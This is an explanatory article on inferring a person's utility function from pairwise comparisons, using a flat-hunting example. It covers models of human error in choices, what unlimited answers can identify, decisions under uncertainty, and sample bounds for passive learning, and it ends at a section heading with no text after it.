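# Learning a utility function from comparisons: how answer errors and the choice of questions affect what can be inferred

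## Utilities, comparisons and models of human error

Learning a utility function from comparisons means inferring what a person values from their choices between pairs of options. A utility function assigns each option a number, which is higher for options the person values more. Few people could write these numbers down themselves, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* calls doing so "typically too much to ask". Comparisons are easier to answer, so the learner asks which of two options the person prefers and repeats this with other pairs until the answers narrow the function down enough to be useful.

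Recommendation systems use comparisons to fit their suggestions to a customer, and roboticists use them to teach robots behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate. Developers of language models use human choices between two answers to the same prompt to train reward models, which are utility functions over a chatbot's answers.

Suppose a person is looking for a flat, and a letting agent scores each one from 0 to 1 on light, quiet and closeness to work. The person's true weights, which set how much each feature counts, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Flat A is bright, noisy and a fair way from work, with scores of (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). Flat B scores (0.4, 0.8, 0.5). A flat's utility is the weighted sum of its scores, so A has a utility of 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.59 and B has a utility of 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.54. The utility gap, the difference in true utility between the two options,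 is 0.05 in favour of A. The learner is given the scores of both flats and has to find the weights.

In symbols, the utility is u(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of option x and w lists their weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) analyses this linear form with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Linearity rules out a person for whom no amount of light makes up for a nightclub downstairs, but it makes each question simple. As *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out, the answer depends only on the difference between the two lists of features, here (0.5, −0.6, −0.1). Choosing A means gaining 0.5 of light and giving up 0.6 of quiet and 0.1 of closeness, and the weights alone determine whether that is a good trade.

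### Response models

A real person might still pick B. A response model is the assumed rule that gives the probability of each answer from the utilities of the options, and the simplest one leaves no room for mistakes. A noise-free answer always names the option with the higher utility:

P(A over B) = 1 if u(A) > u(B), and 0 if u(A) < u(B).

The person then picks A every time, and would do so just as reliably if the gap were a thousandth of its size.

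The constant-error model adds mistakes in the bluntest way. Every answer is wrong with the same probability η, below one half, whatever the options are:

P(better option) = 1 − η.

With η = 0.1 the person picks A nine times out of ten. Under the logistic model, by contrast, mistakes depend on how close the options are:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B)))).

The choice sharpness β determines how quickly errors become rarer as the gap grows. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss. At β = 1 the person picks A over B about 51% of the time, at β = 10 about 62%, and at β = 100 over 99%. A value of β can be interpreted only once the scale of the utilities is fixed, because doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 fixes the scale. Robotics researchers often call the same formula "Boltzmann rational". For the simulated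 people in its experiments, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tuned β until about 95% of the answers agreed with the true utilities. This agreement rate is easier to interpret than β alone.

The idea behind gap-dependent errors is older than any of these uses. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one observer, shown the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions, does not always prefer the same one. He inferred that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates from one look to the next. If the impressions of A and B vary independently around their true values, each following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, their difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation √2·σ, and the person picks A whenever that difference happens to be positive:

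P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is the simplest of the five cases that Thurstone distinguished. For the two flats it gives about 51% at σ = 1 and 64% at σ = 0.1.

Thurstone insisted that he was not assuming a normal distribution. He built his scale from the observed choices and spaced the specimens so that the fluctuations came out normal. A learner who computes utilities from the features of flats can't adjust the spacing this way, because the features and weights already fix it, so normality becomes an assumption that could be false. Thurstone was also modelling a single observer who judges each pair many times. Reward models for chatbots usually extend the model to a group whose members each judge once, an extension he thought less certain for handwriting than for lifted weights.

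The logistic model arose separately. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form, each player i has a positive strength π(i) and beats player j with probability π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)); setting π = exp(β·u) gives the formula above. One way to derive the model is to require that the odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, equal the odds of A over C. Another is to replace the bell curve in Thurstone's model with an extreme-value distribution. Hamilton and colleagues report that the Gaussian and logistic models usually give very similar results once fitted to data, so the choice between them matters much less than the choice between either and a constant error.

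A third flat, C, illustrates this. It is dark, noisy and far from work, with scores (0.2, 0.3, 0.3), and its utility is 0.25, which is 0.34 below A's.

| Response model | A picked over B (gap 0.05) | A picked over C (gap 0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 100% | 100% |
| Constant error, η = 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 51% | 58% |
| Logistic, β = 10 | 62% | 97% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.113 | 62% | 98% |
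| Logistic, β = 10, with 10% random answers | 61% | 92% |

The last row mixes the logistic formula with random answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain why they chose 10%, and instead fits the share of random answers to the data.

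Other variants change what makes a comparison hard. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) assumes that answers are reliable when the gap in utility exceeds some δ and can go either way below it, without assigning probabilities. With δ = 0.1, the person could choose either A or B but would never choose C over A. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) compares rules under which the noise also depends on the distance between the options' features. This might matter for two flats that are identical except that one scores 0.1 higher on light. Their utility gap is 0.05, the same as between A and B, so the plain logistic model with β = 10 predicts that the person chooses the darker flat 38% of the time, which is hard to believe of anyone who likes light. Dividing each gap by the distance between the options' features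 makes this choice easier than the one between A and B, where the person has to trade light for quiet, because the scaled gap is nearly eight times as large.

### Where the errors come from

Some wrong answers are slips, where the person means A but clicks B. Economists call these trembles, and the constant-error model describes them well. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* compares several error models on two samples of 46 people who each faced 90 choices between risky prospects. The best-fitting model combined trembles with random preferences, meaning that a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next. Trembles became rarer as people gained experience.

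Inattention looks similar in the data but depends more on the question, since people read less carefully when little seems to be at stake. When preferences are unsettled, there may be no fixed answer for the person to get wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange with a chatbot more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It classes 25 of them as non-attitudes, responses from people who have no opinion and answer because the task requires it. For example, one person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange of greetings. It classes another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of these, a neutral reply to a question about a celebrity's merits as a role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the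 second. Only four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task. The cases show that "error" covers several different things, but their proportions don't show how often people err in comparisons, because these are ratings, selected for being inconsistent and sorted by the researchers' own judgement.

A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often people err in comparisons. People chose between two chatbot answers to their own earlier queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They took the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each judgement were wrong with a fixed probability, independently on the two occasions, the error rate would be 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. (It would be lower if some people merely moved to "about the same" the second time.) Agreement was 73.9% where the person had first called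 one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Gap-dependent errors would produce a difference in this direction, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance.

Suppose someone picks A over B 62 times out of 100. Under the logistic model, the two flats are close in utility, and the person would rarely choose C over A. Under the constant-error model, the person carelessly gets 38% of all answers wrong and would choose C over A 38% of the time. A third possibility is that the weights change: on some days quiet matters more to the person, and on those days B is the better flat. The variation may even be deliberate. *Stochastic choice and preferences* asked people the same question several times in a row, then asked whether and why they had changed their answers, which allows that they might have had reasons for changing. All of these explanations fit the same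 62 answers, so choosing a response model means making a claim about the person, and what the learner may infer about the weights depends on that claim.

### Three goals

The goal of learning also needs to be settled beforehand. It may be to predict new answers, recover the weights, or make one good decision on the person's behalf.

Ge and colleagues define the first two. Prediction error is the share of new comparisons, drawn from the same source as the old ones, that the learned function gets wrong. They score it against the true utilities, so if A has the higher true utility, predicting A over B is correct even when the person picks B. Weight error is the distance between the estimated and the true weights. An estimate with a smaller weight error can still predict some comparisons less accurately. An estimate of (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) lies only 0.07 from the truth but wrongly ranks B above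 A, by 0.560 to 0.555. An estimate of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) lies more than three times as far away but ranks A and B correctly. Over many varied pairs the closer estimate would normally do better, but if all the pairs are like A and C, both estimates are good enough.

For a decision, the important quantity is the utility the person loses by following the learner's advice. The person loses 0.05 if the learner recommends B instead of the best flat, and 0.34 if it recommends C. If a fourth flat scores higher than all the others on light, quiet and closeness, the learner can recommend it without asking any questions or knowing the weights. Christiano and colleagues similarly wanted to produce behaviour that people would prefer while asking as few questions as possible, and where a true reward function existed, they measured how much of that reward the trained agent collected. Estimating the weights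 themselves, for example to explain a recommendation or to apply them in another city, requires more information.

### Given and chosen comparisons

In passive learning, the learner is given the comparisons. The letting agent might hand over a record of past viewings, each with two flats and the person's choice. The standard theory assumes that the pairs come independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. In active learning, the learner chooses the comparisons, usually one at a time. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes this cycle for investment funds. A modeller designs a pair of products, asks which one the client prefers, uses the choice to narrow the set of possible utility functions, and designs the next pair based on the functions that remain.

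The choice of questions matters because there are many possible questions and people tire of answering them. Scoring each of the three features in steps of 0.1 gives 1,331 different flats and 885,115 pairs. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a few tens of comparisons per person as a plausible number to ask for, and many tens or hundreds as burdensome.

Active learners differ in how freely they can choose their questions. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares a passive and an active way of picking pairs of chatbot answers. The passive method draws every pair with equal probability. The active method draws one answer from those the current system tends to give and the other at random, which concentrates the questions on answers that users are likely to see. Ge and colleagues let their active learner invent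 any pair. They observe that developers of language models are already closer to active than to passive learning, because they curate their pairs carefully before collecting any preferences. They also acknowledge a common complaint that people may not be able to make sense of invented questions. For example, a learner could ask about a flat unlike any in the city, and the person would have to imagine living there to give a useful answer.

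## What unlimited answers can reveal

Even if a person compares every pair of options and answers each question as many times as the learner likes, the learner may still not know the person's utility function, because two different functions can lead to the same answers. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if only one value of that quantity fits the data. Whether comparisons identify a person's weights, or the sizes of the utility gaps between options, depends on how the person errs and which options they compare.

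### Noise-free answers

If the person never errs, repeating a question adds no information, and all the answers together give only a ranking. For the three flats the ranking is A, B, C. The true utilities of 0.59, 0.54 and 0.25 fit it, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Any increasing transformation of the utilities, such as cubing them, leaves every answer unchanged. Economists call a utility function ordinal if the data determine it only up to such transformations. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts that economists in the early twentieth century found that a ranking was all they needed to explain consumer demand, and that many abandoned any richer notion of utility. In a purely ordinal theory it makes no sense to say that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than they prefer tea to herbal tea.

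A cardinal utility function does give such statements meaning. The data then determine the function except for its zero point and the size of its unit, which are the two things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u fits the data, any positive affine transformation of it, a·u + b with a positive and b any number, fits equally well.

Noise-free answers can reveal more than a ranking if the learner already knows something about the form of the utility function. Suppose it knows that utility is linear and can ask about flats with any scores. It repeatedly offers two flats that are equally close to work, one with 0.3 more light and the other with more quiet, and varies the amount of extra quiet. The person's true weights are 0.5 on light, 0.3 on quiet and 0.2 on closeness, so the extra light is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the same as 0.5 of extra quiet. The person therefore chooses the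 brighter flat when the extra quiet is below 0.5 and the quieter flat when it is above 0.5. From this switch, the learner can infer that the weight on light is 0.5/0.3 times the weight on quiet, a ratio of 5 to 3. In similar questions about closeness, the switch comes at 0.75, so the ratio of the weights on light and closeness is 5 to 2. The three weights are therefore proportional to 5, 3 and 2, and because they add up to 1, they must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

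The same argument works for any number of features. Each answer gives the sign of w·d, where w is the list of weights and d is the difference between the two options' lists of features. With differences in every direction, the learner can locate the plane on which w·d = 0, and the weights point at right angles to that plane. The answers don't determine the overall scale of the weights, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no sign.

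Without such a wide choice of options, the learner can infer much less. B is better than C on all three features, so any non-negative weights would put B first, and the learner learns nothing about the weights from that comparison. Choosing A over B rules out some weights but leaves many others, including (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). However many times the person compared these three flats, the learner would still not know how much quiet matters to them.

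Even when the learner knows the weights, the sizes of the utility gaps between flats depend on the assumption that utility is linear. Someone whose utility is the cube of w·φ(x) would give the same answers about every pair of flats. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function relatively cardinal if only its zero and unit can still be chosen freely once the form of the representation is fixed. The linear utility is cardinal in this sense, but the learner has no evidence for it over the cube.

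### What error rates add

Take three options with utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and a person who follows the logistic model with β = 1. Over many repetitions they choose the second option over the first 73% of the time, the third over the second 88% of the time and the third over the first 95% of the time. The learner can undo the logistic formula by taking the logarithm of the odds:

β × utility gap = ln(p / (1 − p)),

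where p is the rate at which the person picks the better option. Before rounding, the odds are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09 to 1, and their logarithms are 1, 2 and 3. These are exactly the gaps. A noise-free person with the same utilities would score 100% on all three comparisons, as would someone with utilities of 0, 2.9 and 3. The person who makes mistakes has told the learner more.

Errors carry cardinal information only if their frequency varies with the utility gap. Under the constant-error model with η = 0.1, the three rates are all 90% whatever the gaps are. Unlimited repetition then shows which option is better and how often the person errs, but not how much better it is.

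Even when choice rates are logistic, the learner can't separate β from the scale of the utilities. With linear utilities, it recovers only β times each weight. If these products are 5, 3 and 2, requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a β of 10, but that requirement is a convention. Someone who cared twice as much about every feature and had half the β would make the same choices at the same rates.

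Taking logarithms of odds also requires choice rates to follow the logistic curve. A weaker assumption is that errors become rarer as the gap grows, under an unknown rule that is the same for all pairs. Equal choice rates then mean equal gaps. With enough options, the learner can find a sequence in which the person picks each option over the previous one at the same rate, and measure larger gaps by counting steps.

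Psychologists have long measured perception in this way. A just noticeable difference is the smallest increase in a stimulus, such as a held weight, that a person detects at some fixed rate, commonly 75%. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) applies the idea to utility, following the psychologist Duncan Luce. In Luce's example, nobody can tell a cup of coffee with one grain of sugar from a cup with two, or two from three, yet most people care how sweet their coffee is. He proposed that a person strictly prefers one option to another only when the gap exceeds a threshold δ. If x is between four and five thresholds above y, and y is between one and two thresholds above z, we can call the gap between x and y larger than the gap between y and z. Argenziano and Gilboa call the utility function "almost unique" because the number of steps is fixed, although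 the function's shape within a step is not. For the logistic person with β = 1, a 75% step is a gap of about 1.1, so the options at 0 and 1 would count as too close to distinguish.

Gaps measured from errors may not show how much a person cares. Baccelli and Mongin retell a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, or between the pony and a better bicycle, but he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he chooses the pony over the ordinary bicycle 52% of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 52% of the time, the logistic gaps add up to a predicted rate of only 54% for the better bicycle over the ordinary one. The true rate is close to 100%, because the two bicycles are so alike that they are easy to compare. No single set of utilities fits all three rates under the logistic model, or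 under any other model in which errors depend only on the gap.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example from chatbots. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with it, and almost everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The two choice rates are nearly the same, though the second improvement matters far more. Under the logistic model, rates of 99.9% and 99.99% correspond to utility gaps of 6.9 and 9.2, but at such rates most of the remaining errors are probably slips, which have little to do with the gap. Argenziano and Gilboa's example has a similar weakness. They point out that a person with a kitchen scale could tell close amounts of sugar apart. The scale would multiply the number of noticeable steps without changing how much the person likes sugar.

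Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choice rates do not measure strength of preference. This seems right in general, since a choice rate measures how reliably someone picks an option, and that reliability has causes other than strength of preference. The distinction matters less when the goal is only to predict further choices of the same kind, because the fitted utilities then need only reproduce the rates.

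### Rewards that build up over time

Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips of a robot. Each clip contains many steps, and the learner has to infer a reward for every step. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove what unlimited comparisons reveal about these rewards. Their environment has a finite number of states. A transition is a move from one state to the next through an action, and the reward function gives each transition a number. A trajectory is an endless chain of transitions, and a fragment is a finite one. The utility of either is its return, the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (below 1) once for every step of delay.

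Their theorems list the changes to the reward function that would leave all the answers the same. The simplest is a mask, which alters the rewards of transitions that are impossible or that the agent can't reach from any starting state. Positive linear scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation changes the rewards of single transitions in any way that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero.

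Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every transition. In effect, the agent receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. Suppose a robot goes from its starting point to a corridor for a reward of 0, then from the corridor to its charging dock for a reward of 10, and then stops. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the corridor has a potential of 5 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second becomes 10 − 5 = 5. Part of the reward has moved to an earlier step, but the return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. If all starting states instead have the same nonzero potential k, every return falls by k, so no comparison between whole trajectories changes.

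| Comparisons | What they leave open about the rewards |
|---|---|
| Fragments, logistic errors, β known (Theorem 3.8) | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories from a starting state, logistic errors, β known (Theorem 3.9) | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Fragments, noise-free (Theorem 3.10) | Impossible transitions and at least the scale; in some environments, any zero-preserving monotonic transformation |
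| Whole trajectories, noise-free (Theorem 3.11) | At least everything in the second row and the scale; in some environments more |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, noise-free (Theorem 3.12) | Exactly everything in the second row and the scale |

The proof of Theorem 3.8 uses the same logarithm of odds as the example with utilities of 0, 1 and 3. The person compares a single transition with a fragment of length zero, whose return is 0, so the log-odds divided by β give the reward of that transition. Comparisons between whole trajectories have no such zero point, so the learner can find only the differences between returns. The first result therefore depends on a rather strange question, because the person has to compare one step of behaviour with none.

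How much can be inferred from noise-free comparisons of fragments depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues construct one environment with a single state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice returns exactly as much as taking the second action once, and a person who answers without noise reports the tie. Only rewards in the same ratio preserve this tie, so the ranking identifies everything about the rewards except their scale. In their other environment, the first transition has a positive reward and all later ones have zero reward. Every fragment is worth either that positive reward or zero, so any positive value for the first reward would fit the ranking.

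Skalse and colleagues stress that the logistic results hold only for that exact form of noise and only with infinite data. If one answer in ten were random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a learner using the log-odds for the three options with utilities of 0, 1 and 3 would infer gaps of 0.89, 1.68 and 2.28 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets for chatbots typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which isn't enough to determine a choice rate. A learner can partly get around this by assuming that one function, such as a linear one, covers all pairs, so that answers about different pairs can replace repeated answers about the same pair. The results don't establish how well this works with a limited number of answers. The learner also needs to know β. Otherwise, logistic comparisons also don't determine the scale, and the second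 row of the table becomes identical to the last.

### When outcomes are uncertain

A ranking is enough for a decision if the learner knows what each option leads to, since it can pick the highest-ranked one. It may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the person can sign for flat B today or hold out for flat A, with an 80% chance of getting A and a 20% chance of ending up in C. With the true utilities, holding out is worth 0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.522 on average. B is worth 0.54, so they should sign.

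Cubing the utilities changes none of the person's answers about the flats themselves, but it makes A, B and C worth 0.205, 0.157 and 0.016. Holding out is then worth 0.167 on average, more than B, so the advice is now to hold out. A learner with only noise-free comparisons of flats cannot choose between the two recommendations, even though it knows the ranking of every possible flat. Skalse and colleagues find the same for agents. In a fixed environment, most of the data sources they study are enough to compute the best behaviour, but noise-free comparisons of fragments are not enough in some environments that involve chance.

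Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result for language models. A developer has to choose between whole models, each of which answers many prompts, but each comparison covers answers to only one prompt. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other does better on two further prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is much worse overall. Their theorem is that no algorithm given only such rankings can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every possible set of models. This is a worst-case result, and rankings would be enough if one model gave the better answer to every prompt. They also report that 27% of prompts got worse during a training run in which the overall fit to people's choices improved, so trade-offs between prompts occur in practice. They propose asking people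 directly how much each improvement is worth to them.

The learner can also ask the person to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise, and vary that probability. At 80% the person takes B, and at 90% they take the gamble. The switch comes at 85.3%, which is 0.29/0.34, so B lies about 85% of the way from C to A in utility. The person with cubed utilities would switch at about 75%, so the question at 80% alone distinguishes the two people. Each answer halves the range in which the switch can lie, so ten answers locate it to within a tenth of a percentage point. The person makes no errors, and the cardinal information comes entirely from the probabilities in the questions.

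In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose average value ranks all the lotteries as the person does. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Theorem 3.12 applies their result to trajectories, and shows that noise-free choices between lotteries reveal as much about the rewards as logistic choices between sure trajectories do when β is unknown.

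Another version of the question keeps the chances even and varies only the outcomes. If someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y, then u(w) + u(z) is greater than u(x) + u(y), so the gap in utility between w and x is greater than the gap between y and z. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 1957 experiment in which Davidson, Suppes and Siegel tried to measure utility this way, with stakes of a few cents. The researchers had trouble finding an event that people treated as an even chance. People seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even, so the researchers had a die engraved with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. The data did not settle whether people were maximising average utility.

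Even perfect data of this kind don't show, on their own, whether someone who refuses to gamble on A at odds below 85% finds B almost as good as A or simply hates taking risks with their home. Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin agree, that the conditions behind the theorem concern choices between risks, so the resulting gaps describe attitudes to risk unless someone adds further assumptions. This makes no difference to advice about whether to hold out for flat A, because the advice should take the person's attitude to risk into account. It does matter if the learner wants to know how much better A is than B when nothing is uncertain.

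For that purpose Baccelli and Mongin favour comparisons between exchanges, an idea from a 1955 paper by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet. For example, a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer might be asked whether she would rather trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her answer compares two differences in utility without involving probabilities. Ten years later Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried to measure utility differences this way.

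Many everyday decisions are gambles, like the choices in lottery questions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies what a learner can infer from observing such decisions. Its main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one carries a loss of 1 − c, where c lies between 0 and 1 and expresses the doctor's priorities. (Four separate losses, one for each combination of decision and truth, would reduce to this single number, because only their relative differences affect what the doctor does.) If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c × (1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c) × q, so treating is better exactly when q is greater than c. A doctor who starts treating when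 the probability reaches 20% therefore has c = 0.2, and regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as a needless treatment.

The learner finds c by looking for the probability at which the doctor's decisions change. If every diagnosis were certain, there would be nothing to find. Any doctor would treat all the patients with heart attacks and none of the others, whatever their c, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can then recover c reliably from any number of decisions. With uncertain cases, the number of decisions needed is at most

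ln(2/δ) / (p × ε),

where ε is the acceptable error in c, δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target, and p is roughly the density of cases near the doctor's threshold. If the probabilities of heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p equals 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. Patients whose condition is obvious contribute almost nothing, just as comparisons between B and C revealed nothing about the weights.

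The method still works for some doctors who decide badly. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses those two as well as possible. A learner that knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from the same two readings, and the same formula still holds. If the learner doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, it can still recover c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Laidlaw and Russell see this as an advantage over the logistic model, which allows for random mistakes but not for a doctor who makes the same mistake every time. Their result still requires a precise account of the doctor's limitations. Knowing only that the decisions are close to optimal is not enough to identify c, even with unlimited data.

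Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the learner and the doctor both know how likely a heart attack is for each set of symptoms. If a doctor treats patients whose real risk is 20%, believing it is 40%, the learner will conclude that c is 0.2 when it is really 0.4. The same problem arises if the doctor knows the right probabilities but gives small ones too much weight, as people do according to prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice. Laidlaw and Russell leave such departures from expected utility to future work.

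## Learning from comparisons the learner did not choose

Suppose the letting agent has only a file of the client's past choices between pairs of flats and can't ask more questions. Ge and colleagues assume that utility is linear and work out when a file of limited size is enough. The answer depends on whether the agent wants to predict the client's choices or find the weights in the client's utility function, on whether the client makes mistakes, and on which pairs are in the file.

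### Dividing comparisons with a plane

Δ is the difference between the features of the two flats. As before, an error-free answer gives the sign of w·Δ. With three features, each comparison is a point in three-dimensional space. The client chooses the first flat if the point lies on one side of the plane w·Δ = 0, and the second flat if it lies on the other. Each side is a half-space, so predicting the client's choices means finding the plane from a sample of points labelled by side. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1950s.

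Theorem 1 applies a classic result from that work. If the client never errs, the number of comparisons that the agent needs is of the order of

(m + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where m is the number of features, ε is the acceptable prediction error, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target because the file happens to be unrepresentative. This holds for any source of pairs, as long as the new comparisons come from the same source. The agent can use any weights that agree with all the answers, and linear programming finds such weights quickly.

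Agreement is enough because bad weights rarely agree with every comparison in a large set. Weights with a prediction error above 5% have less than a 1% chance of agreeing with all of 90 random comparisons. There are infinitely many weights, but with three features they can produce at most about 8,000 different sets of answers to 90 comparisons, because a plane through the origin can divide 90 points in only that many ways. That number grows as a power of the number of comparisons, while the chance that given bad weights agree with them all falls exponentially, so after a few hundred comparisons there are probably no bad weights left. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it mainly shows how the number of comparisons needed grows. Halving the acceptable error doubles that number, which also rises in proportion to the number of features.

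### Near-ties

Let F(z) be the probability that the client picks an option whose utility is z higher than the other's. If F is continuous at zero, the client's error rate approaches 50% as the utility gap shrinks. Ge and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that no learner can then predict efficiently for every source of pairs, where "efficiently" means that the number of comparisons grows no faster than a polynomial in m, 1/ε and 1/δ. The theorem covers the logistic and Gaussian models but not the constant-error model, in which F jumps from η to 1 − η at zero. When errors are constant, learners can predict efficiently whatever the source of pairs.

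The proof uses a file that contains a single near-tie, repeated many times. If the utility gap between the two flats is 0.001 and β is 10, the client picks the better flat 50.25% of the time, and the agent needs about 108,000 answers to identify it with 95% confidence. Ge and colleagues choose a gap so small that the error rate is within e^(−1/ε) of one half, so the required number of answers is at least of the order of e^(1/ε), which is 485 million for ε = 0.05. The argument proves more than they claim, because the gap can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every source.

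The result depends heavily on measuring error as the share of comparisons the agent predicts wrongly, regardless of how much utility is at stake. New comparisons come from the same source, so the agent only has to predict this one near-tie, and its error rate is either 0% or 100%. But a client who follows the wrong prediction loses only 0.001 in utility, compared with 0.34 for moving into C instead of A. The theorem is correct, but the failure it describes would hardly matter to an agent who wants to give good advice.

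To rule out such files, Ge and colleagues limit how many near-ties the source may produce. The Tsybakov noise condition requires that, for every t up to one half,

share of comparisons with an error rate of at least ½ − t ≤ A × t^(α/(1−α)),

where A and α are constants and a larger α allows fewer near-ties. Take a client with β = 10 and a source whose gaps range evenly from 0 to 0.5. The error rate exceeds 40% only for gaps below 0.041, which make up 8% of the comparisons, and it exceeds 45% only for gaps below 0.020, which make up 4%. Halving t halves the share, so the exponent is 1 and α is one half.

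They also require the pairs to be "well-behaved", a condition from *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020). Viewed along any three directions, the pairs must not bunch up anywhere, must not leave a hole around the centre, and must become exponentially rarer far away from it. A file with one repeated pair fails. Strictly, any finite list of flats fails too, although a long and varied list comes close to passing.

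Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a learner can find the dividing half-space in polynomial time under these two conditions if the pairs vary equally in all directions. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and searches for a group of comparisons in which the guess contradicts most of the answers. On average, the true weights have no such group, because every answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Any other weights have one, which the algorithm uses to improve the guess. The number of comparisons needed grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to 1/α.

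Ge and colleagues restate this as Theorem 3, and in Theorem 4 they apply it to comparisons. If the pairs are well-behaved and F is not too flat around zero, a learner can predict efficiently, and they check that the logistic and Gaussian models qualify. The gap w·Δ is itself one of the directions in which pairs vary, so if pairs can't bunch up in any direction, few of them can have tiny gaps. (The published proof takes a longer route, and some of its steps fail for small gaps, but this argument leads to the same conclusion.)

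These theorems measure prediction error against the client's true preferences, so checking predictions against the client's actual answers can mislead an agent. On near-ties where the client's error rate is 45%, a correct prediction matches the answer 55% of the time and a wrong one 45% of the time. An agent who gets a tenth of all pairs backwards, all of them such near-ties, therefore matches only one percentage point fewer of the answers than an agent who gets every pair right. Diakonikolas and colleagues note more generally that a learner whose error rate on noisy answers is within a constant factor of the best possible may still not have identified the true function.

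With plenty of varied comparisons, a high error rate may do little harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 simulated comparisons with logistic errors, which made 33.6% of the answers differ from the noise-free ones. These models followed the same scaling trend as models trained on noise-free answers, though slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy answers only when there are more comparisons.

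### Pairs without a trade-off

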